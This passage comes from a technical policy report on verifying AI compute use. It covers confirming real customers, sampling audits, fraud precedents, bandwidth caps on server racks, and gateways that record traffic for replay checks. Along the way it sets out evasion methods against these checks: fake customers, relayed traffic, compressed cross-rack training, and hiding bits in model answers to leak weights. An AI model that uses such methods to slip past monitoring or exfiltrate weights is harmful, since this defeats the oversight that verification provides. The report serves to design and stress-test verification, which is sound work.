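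The harder case is a facility that never changes its model. It could generate answers with the declared weights and send them, as ordinary replies, to a "customer" who uses them to train a different model in another building. Denain and Wu list generating such synthetic data among the research costs that exceed the cost of final training runs. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored chips only run permitted models, and this facility would pass that test. To detect this, the inspector would have to know who sent the requests and what they did with the answers.

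### Possible proofs of an outside customer

**Payment and tax records** show that money changed hands, but an operator can fake customers by giving front companies money to spend on the service. If such companies bought half the reference unit's tokens, about $1 million a month would circulate. At an assumed transaction fee of 3 percent, this would cost the operator $30,000 a month plus any tax the companies could not reclaim. The records reveal customers' names and spending, so an independent auditor might examine them and give the inspector only totals and a list of discrepancies.

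**Connection records from independent carriers** show how much data reached a network and when. The operator can defeat this check by renting machines elsewhere and sending requests from them. Full records would also expose when and where people use the service. To limit this exposure, the inspector could pick a few hundred requests and ask the carrier only whether a matching connection existed for each. If the user's connection ends at a relay, the company that runs the relay holds the relevant records.

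**Requests signed by clients** carry a signature that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. It proves that the operator didn't alter the request or add it to the log later under a customer's name. But an operator can generate a million keys in minutes, so signatures are useful only if someone other than the operator has checked who holds each key. A customer's requests can also be linked to each other through the key, unless the customer replaces it regularly.

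**Anonymous credentials** avoid that link. In Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardized in 2024, an issuer signs a single-use pass after someone it trusts has checked the client. One version uses blind signatures. In simplified form, the client chooses a secret serial number *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer applies its private key *d*:

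(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r*

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number. The client divides by *r* and keeps *m*^*d*, a valid signature on a number the issuer never saw. The service can check the signature, but neither the service nor the issuer can tell from it which client received the pass.

A pass shows only that some client once met the issuer's conditions. The operator could buy passes from real people or run racks of real phones. Issuers can ration passes, but limiting requests would do little against reinforcement learning, because each answer can be very long. Lambert reports that Beam generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 chips, or about 87,000 a day for every 256 chips. At one pass per rollout and 100 passes per person per day, 870 people would be enough for 256 chips. The operator would need more people if each rollout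 involved several requests. Rationing generated tokens would be a stricter control.

**Identity schemes for software agents** tie requests to the organization that runs the agent. In Web Bot Auth, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, an agent signs its web requests, and the organization publishes the key for checking the signatures. An inspector can use a signature to identify which organization to question, but not the person the agent works for. The signature does not show that the organization is independent of the operator, or that anyone asked the agent to do anything.

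**Confirmation by a sample of customers** is more direct. The inspector, or an intermediary that both sides accept, asks selected customers whether they used the service in a given week and roughly how much. Only those customers lose their privacy. Fake customers may also reply, possibly faster than real ones, so the inspector should find the contact details independently and look for evidence that each customer had a use for the service's output, such as a working product or employees who remember using the service.

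For **test requests**, the inspector opens ordinary accounts in several countries, without telling the operator, and pays for answers. This shows that outsiders can use the service. It also tests the other proofs, because the inspector knows which records should exist. If 300 test requests all appear correctly in the operator's log, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such requests are missing or mislabeled. If a carrier or payment company can't find the inspector's own transactions, it is keeping poor records. Test requests reveal nothing about other users, but they also can't show that the other accounts are real.

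### How many accounts to check

The earlier formula for finding false records also gives the number of accounts to check, *k*. If a share *p* of accounts is invented and all of those fail the check, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one requires

*k* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

In practice, some invented accounts will pass. The last column below assumes that only 30 percent of them fail.

| Share of accounts that are invented | Checks needed if all of them fail | Checks needed if 30% of them fail |
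|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 |
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |

The inspector should select accounts in proportion to the tokens they receive. Suppose that five of the clients of the Alibaba model with 2,412 clients are invented and together receive half the tokens. If the inspector chose clients at random, it would have to check about 1,090 of them for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If it instead picked tokens at random and checked the client that received each one, five picks would give a 97 percent chance. An operator could respond by spreading its requests over thousands of small accounts, but it would then need thousands of convincing identities.

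Small samples provide only weak evidence that projects are labeled correctly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they use their chips. The reports would describe, for example, 30 projects labeled as not advancing AI capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. By the same formula, a sample of 30 has at least a 95 percent chance of including a mislabeled project only if such projects use at least 9.5 percent of the computing in that category.

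Some real customers will also fail checks because they have moved, forgotten, or don't wish to talk to an inspector. If 20 percent of honest accounts fail, a sample of 299 will contain about 60 honest failures, give or take 7. Three invented accounts would not noticeably change that total. The inspector has to investigate each failure, and that work may limit the sample size more than the statistics do.

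### Precedents in advertising and auditing

Online advertisers also need to confirm that requests come from real users. They pay for each view of an advertisement, so a dishonest website can earn money by having software load its pages. Advertisers hire verification companies to filter out this "invalid traffic."

Internet addresses alone are weak proof that a request came from a household. An advertising fraud called Methbot closely resembles the deception an inspector would face. According to an indictment that the US Department of Justice unsealed in 2018, the group behind Methbot rented more than 1,900 servers in data centers and programmed them to load advertisements while imitating human mouse movements. The group registered more than 650,000 internet addresses to make the servers look like home computers. The scheme ran for about two years and took more than $7 million from advertisers.

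Verification companies also miss simpler cases. In 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that leading verification companies had accepted traffic from bots that identified themselves as bots. DoubleVerify, one of those companies, disputed the findings and sued. The overall failure rate is unknown, because industry figures for invalid traffic count only what the companies caught.

Financial auditors have more power than advertisers, since they can demand contracts and write to a company's customers and banks, but they still miss large frauds. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor had relied for three years on documents from the company and a trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money.

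The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the Chinese coffee chain Luckin had fabricated more than $300 million in sales in 2019 and early 2020 by having related parties make purchases. Investigators had earlier sent about 1,500 people to film customers entering the chain's shops and had collected more than 25,000 receipts. In an anonymous report published by the investment firm Muddy Waters, they concluded that Luckin had overstated the number of items sold per shop by at least 69 percent in one quarter and 88 percent in the next. This evidence came from outside the company's books, but gathering it took a great deal of labor, and an AI service has no shops where investigators could watch customers arrive.

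Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. They based this on the extra frauds found among former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditing firm whose clients got new auditors and closer scrutiny after it collapsed in 2002. In an earlier study, they credited auditors with exposing about 10 percent of cases and employees with 17 percent. These figures cover many kinds of fraud, but they suggest that an inspector should not rely on a clean audit alone, and that protecting whistleblowers may uncover as much as examining accounts.

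### When the state is also the customer

Auditors can usually trust banks, but a government operator may control them, along with the tax office, carriers, identity issuers and companies that would swear to be customers. More evidence from domestic sources would then add little, because one ministry could make it all agree.

Foreign customers are better evidence than domestic ones because their governments can confirm that they exist. An inspector could accept foreign demand after checking a sample and treat domestic demand as unconfirmed. This would disadvantage an honest government whose service is mainly for its own citizens, and a dishonest one could still pay foreign companies to send requests.

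Comparing the number of users a facility would need with the population can rule out the most extreme claims. At DeepSeek's published speeds, a facility with 200,000 chips would generate about 26 trillion tokens a day. If a typical chat user received 10,000 tokens a day, the facility would need 2.6 billion users. But if each customer ran an agent that generated 10 million tokens a day, 2.6 million customers would be enough, and a large country could plausibly claim that many.

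### Internal use and chains of agents

Much honest use has no outside customer. For example, staff use models to write code, and safety researchers test them. Dean and Larsen count this work as internal inference, a broad category that also includes reinforcement-learning rollouts. They propose that companies record each serving workload's chip time, model, account and number of tokens, and whether its output feeds into training. Companies would also keep the text, except for customers who have asked for no data retention. A dishonest operator would have an obvious reason to put its invented customers under that exception, so such accounts need more checking than others.

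Outside auditors would verify these records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on such audits, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publishes its own allocation and says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error in these disclosures to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. In a facility with 200,000 chips, that would be 12,000 chips, more than Beam used for reinforcement learning. Their proposal is also for companies, which have less control over their surroundings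 than a state does.

Agents that call other agents raise a different problem, because one customer's request may lead to hundreds of calls, most of them from software that the operator runs. An inspector who counted all of these calls as internal would penalize an honest agent service, but an operator could exploit the opposite rule by starting a chain itself and describing the later calls as customer demand. Dean and Larsen's records for research jobs link each job to the agent that started it and to the jobs it started in turn. Similar links between serving requests would let an inspector trace a call back to its origin. Two operators could still have their agents send each other work, so the inspector also has to look for money and requests that circulate within a small group.

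### What counts as an outside user

A customer can be real, independent and willing to pay, and still be training a model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation (training one model on the output of another). Those exchanges would have counted as ordinary serving under a rule that required only that the customer exist.

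An agreement would therefore have to settle at least four points:

- **Independence.** The operator must not own, control or fund the customer, directly or through another company. For a state operator, this has to cover ministries, armed forces and state-owned companies.
- **Origin.** The user is whoever started the chain of requests, not the last piece of software in it.
- **Use of the answers.** Answers that someone uses to train a model above the agreed size count as training, whoever requested them. The same applies if only the scores of the answers go into training.
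- **Unconfirmed requests.** The rule has to say how to count tokens when nobody can establish who asked for them.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest principles for a related definition. It should still work if companies relabel their activities, and experts should be able to agree on how it applies. It should err toward counting harmless work as restricted rather than the reverse. They would also ignore activities that need little computing. Under that approach, unconfirmed tokens would count as internal use and draw on a fixed allowance.

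The size of the allowance is hard to set. If an honest service can confirm only 80 percent of its tokens, a facility with 200,000 chips needs an allowance of 40,000 chips, almost four times as many as Beam used for reinforcement learning. A smaller allowance would force the service to turn away anonymous customers or shut down some of its chips.

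## Imposing limits instead of judging appearances

Most of the checks described so far compare a facility with an honest service, so a good enough imitation can pass. An agreement could instead limit what the operator can do. If a device caps the data that a group of chips can exchange with anything outside the group, a large training run can't get the bandwidth it needs, however much its traffic looks like serving. Padding then makes training harder, because dummy data takes up bandwidth that gradients could have used. Another option is to record everything that leaves the building. The operator can still send dummy data, but it may later have to explain any of it.

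### Setting a bandwidth cap

Scher and Thiergart considered groups of 128 H100s training the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. In ordinary training, each group would need to send and receive 131 GB/s. They assumed that an evasive operator could synchronize a hundredth as often and compress each exchange a hundredfold, reducing the need to 13.1 MB/s. To slow even that training by a factor of about 100, they suggested a cap of 125 kB/s (1 megabit per second) in each direction. Serving text would need at most 85 kB/s, at 17 bits per token.

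Such a tight cap leaves little room for other data. An operator that streams answers in JSON would have to add the formatting outside the capped group. Loading the model once under the cap would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow a short burst at full speed, perhaps every 48 hours.

Lucid Computing's 2026 design has a cap a thousand times as high, but adds other obstacles. Each group is one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with enough memory to serve a model of about 6 trillion weights, which the company estimates is the size of current frontier models. A rack may transfer up to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router assigns each incoming request to a rack at random, and racks can't contact one another directly.

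The company derives the cap from the most that a fully busy rack could read and write. Reading one token takes about 800 billion operations with such a model, and the rack can sustain 360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

360 × 10¹⁵ / (800 × 10⁹) = 450,000 tokens per second

At four bytes per token, 450,000 tokens a second is 1.8 MB/s, which the company triples to allow for packaging. The rack can generate about 100,000 tokens a second, or 1 to 2 MB/s of text. The cap is about 120 MB/s, twice what prompts full of images could require. A chat service that wraps every token in 250 bytes of JSON would send 25 MB/s, which is also under the cap.

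### The claimed slowdown

Lucid Computing designed the system to stop someone from training a model of 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of frontier models. Training it would take about 480 TB of memory, and a rack has 30.5 TB, so one copy would need at least 16 racks. DiLoCo doesn't help, because each group of machines has to hold a whole copy. The operator would have to give each rack some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results, called activations, from rack to rack for every token. Because the router picks racks at random, only about one message in 16 would reach a rack that could use it.

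The company estimates the slowdown as at least

*T* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

Here *T* is the speed at which a rack would train without limits (12,000 tokens a second), *S* is the number of racks that share the model, and *b* is the size of the activations for one token (32,768 bytes). The share of racks that can use a given message is *f*, and *β* is the cap. Each token crosses every boundary twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass:

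12,000 × 30 × 32,768 / (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 1,500

If the operator compresses the activations to a quarter of their size, the slowdown falls to about 370-fold. The company claims at least 350-fold. With a 370-fold slowdown, a training run that would normally take 440 racks three months would take 10,000 racks about four years.

Like the company's traffic figures, this estimate comes from an AI research tool, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 Gb/s would reduce the slowdown from 350 to 35. It might also fall to about 25 if the operator could choose which racks share a router, so the company wants an auditor to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

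The most doubtful assumption is about how far this traffic can be compressed. Lucid Computing treats even eightfold compression as unproven for a model of this size. But *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) reports compressing it up to a hundredfold while training models with billions of weights over 80-megabit connections. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls this way of training across distant machines "now well established."

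Such compression seems to make models worse. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods at 100-fold and 128-fold compression on models with up to 8 billion weights, and every method reduced model quality. With the best method, models of 2 and 3.5 billion weights typically gave the correct next token about three-quarters of the probability that an uncompressed model gave it. An operator would need extra training to make up for that, and nobody has shown that a 60-trillion-weight model would tolerate such compression. If it did, the formula would give a slowdown of about 15-fold.

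### Models that fit inside one rack

The design is not claimed to stop training of models that fit inside one rack, and such models can be large. At the training speed Lucid Computing assumes, a single rack could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on about 6 trillion tokens in 60 days.

The earlier figures for DiLoCo suggest that such a run could still spread efficiently over many racks, although the company says that the cap and the router would at least prevent this. The 0.34 TB exchange calculated for a model with 671 billion weights takes 45 minutes at 125 MB/s, while a rack would need about 29 minutes for 500 training steps. The run would therefore take only about one and a half times as long as without the cap, provided the racks kept computing during the exchange and the model still learned properly. Random routing would hardly hinder the run, because every rack needs the same average.

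Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 kB/s, the same exchange would take 31 days. An agreement that restricts models of today's size therefore needs a cap much closer to theirs, with separate arrangements for images and for loading models. Even that cap would not affect a training run that stays inside one group, so the groups should be no larger than the declared service requires.

### The burden on honest services

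Under the Lucid Computing design, racks may only answer requests. When a model needs to search the web or run code, software outside the rack has to do it and send back the result as a new request. The company expects this to be manageable for ordinary text services but much more disruptive for fine-tuning and research.

Random routing also makes cached context much less useful. With at least 100 racks behind each router, the next turn of a conversation will almost always reach a rack that hasn't stored the earlier turns. In the DeepSeek agent tasks described earlier, 98.7 percent of the context came from the cache. Without it, the racks would process about 77 times as many prompt tokens. Ordinary chat would be affected less, since conversations are shorter and every rack could keep a copy of common system prompts. Lucid Computing says the effect on performance needs more research, but for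 agent services this could be the design's largest drawback.

### A gateway that records what leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording traffic instead of restricting it. Their gateway would sit where traffic enters and leaves the building, after the point where the operator removes the users' encryption. It would work as follows:

1. The operator and the inspector generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
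2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and sets padding bits to zero. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection.
3. It holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages that an operator could hide in their timing.
4. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
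5. The operator stores the contents for as long as the agreement requires.
6. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching records to an isolated checking facility, which hashes them again and performs a replay check, rerunning the recorded requests on the declared model to see whether the answers match.

The re-timing destroys the bursts and gaps that traffic classification depends on. An inspector who also wants to study those patterns needs a separate tap on the data center's side of the gateway.

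Hashes protect users only if each one covers enough text. A language model may have about 200,000 possible tokens, so an inspector could identify a single hashed token by trying them all. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

Storage costs little compared with the chips. In the worst case considered, 100,000 GPUs would stream 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

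### How a replay check works

The main technical difficulty is that a language model may not give the same answer to the same prompt twice. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. That order can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the chip is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, which can change all the text after it.

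*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by recording the random seed that the service used to choose each token. The checker feeds the whole recorded conversation to its own copy of the model at once, which is three to five times as fast as generating it again. At each position, it works out which token the model should have picked with that seed. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest were usually close alternatives. A different model, or the same model with altered settings, produces more and larger mismatches. In the paper's tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had stored the weights at lower precision. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and the checker used different chips.

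Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a checker can usually reproduce the results of ordinary serving software exactly if it knows the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes while the service runs, and logging it takes one integer per forward pass. Cankaya's emulator also reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, and the method has not been extended to training or to other companies' chips.

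### How many records to challenge

The inspector needs to rerun only a random sample of the records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the chance of catching an operator as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of records misreported and *k* is the number of random records challenged. If the operator misreports 0.1 percent of its records (*p* = 0.001), 3,200 challenges give the 96 percent chance mentioned earlier. In a facility with 200,000 chips that each produce the same number of records, 0.1 percent of the records is the output of 200 chips. Catching misreporting a tenth as common with the same confidence takes ten times as many challenges.

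Cankaya calculates that three server processors could rerun 3,200 requests of typical length in a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Reproducing the rounding exactly would take at least ten times as many processors.

The inspector also has to allow for honest errors. If hardware or software faults spoiled one record in 10,000, an honest operator would have a 27 percent chance of at least one mismatch in 3,200 challenges. Under Cankaya's working paper, a record that is missing or has the wrong hash therefore fails the challenge outright, but an answer that the checker can't reproduce leads to an investigation. The paper leaves open what that investigation should involve.

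The checking facility needs the operator's model and real conversations, so the operator has to trust it not to leak them. Cankaya suggests an isolated site inside the data center with three sets of machines, one chosen by each side and one by a third party. A result may leave only if all three sets agree. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, might eventually replace this facility. With current methods, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a 13-billion-weight model. If none failed, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules. But the proofs don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding.

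### What recording leaves open

If the checker tolerates small mismatches, an operator can use them to hide information in genuine answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that replay checks could reduce the capacity for hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of its theoretical maximum. From their result, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain. At 2,000 tokens a second each, 200,000 GPUs could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues expect exactly reproducible computation to push the figure toward zero.

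A larger gap is that the gateway, like any edge tap, misses training inside the building. An operator could keep the trained model there without falsifying any records. It couldn't secretly serve that model through the gateway, because the answers would fail the replay check, but it could wait until the agreement ended. To find the training, the inspector still needs taps on the interconnect or an account of how the chips' time was used. Cankaya also describes removing a hidden model by filling a machine's memory with random data, then using surprise queries to check that all of the data are still there. For a group of servers, this would take tens of minutes for main memory and hours for drives.

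### Comparing the approaches

| | Passive classification | Bandwidth cap | Recording with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Unknown against a determined disguise | Slows training that has to cross group boundaries, by an amount that depends on the cap | Strong for what leaves the site, but indirect for what happens inside |
| Cost | Taps at under 0.01% to about 1.5% of the hardware they monitor | Standard network equipment, plus lost caching if routing is random | Taps, storage and a checking facility, with a target below 10% and ideally below 1% |
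| Privacy | Reveals sizes and timing | Reveals only volumes | Sends the inspector hashes, but needs real conversations and model weights for checks |
| Burden on honest operators | Answering false alarms | Rebuilding services to stay under the cap | Logging settings and storing all output |
| Readiness | Taps exist, but nobody has tested detectors against disguised traffic | Prototypes exist, but not of the full Lucid Computing design | Components exist, but nobody has built the whole system |

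A cap is the quickest way to restrict very large runs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install a software version in a couple of person-weeks. Because an operator could tamper with it, an agreement between rival states would have to put the cap in separate equipment that both sides can check. Scher and Thiergart thought this would be feasible in less than two years.

Recording with replay is more useful in the long run because it directly tests whether the declared model produced the answers. It also places fewer restrictions on honest operators. Lucid Computing presents its own design as a first step toward such a system. A cap hinders hidden training inside the site, and a gateway makes the results hard to take out or use, so the two also cover different weaknesses. Classification would then serve mainly to decide which facilities to examine more closely.

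### Reinforcement learning and physical security

Neither a bandwidth cap nor a replay check can distinguish a customer's request from one that produces data for reinforcement learning. The answers fit under the cap, and they pass the replay check if they come from the declared model. A cap makes it harder to keep replacing the model, because sending 6 TB of new weights to a rack at 125 MB/s would take more than 13 hours, though updating only a small set of weights would be faster. Scher and Thiergart warn that caps might not slow development much if generating training data came to dominate the cost of training.

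Both approaches also fail if data can bypass the equipment. A cap requires protection around every group of chips, because a single hidden 400 Gb/s cable between two racks could carry 400 times the permitted traffic. A gateway at the edge lets the machines inside communicate freely, so only the outer boundary needs guarding, with cameras, control over who enters, and sensors for radio and sound.

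Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to leak out. The checking facility needs stricter protection, because it handles the operator's secrets on machines that the inspector controls, and even a few leaked bits could matter.
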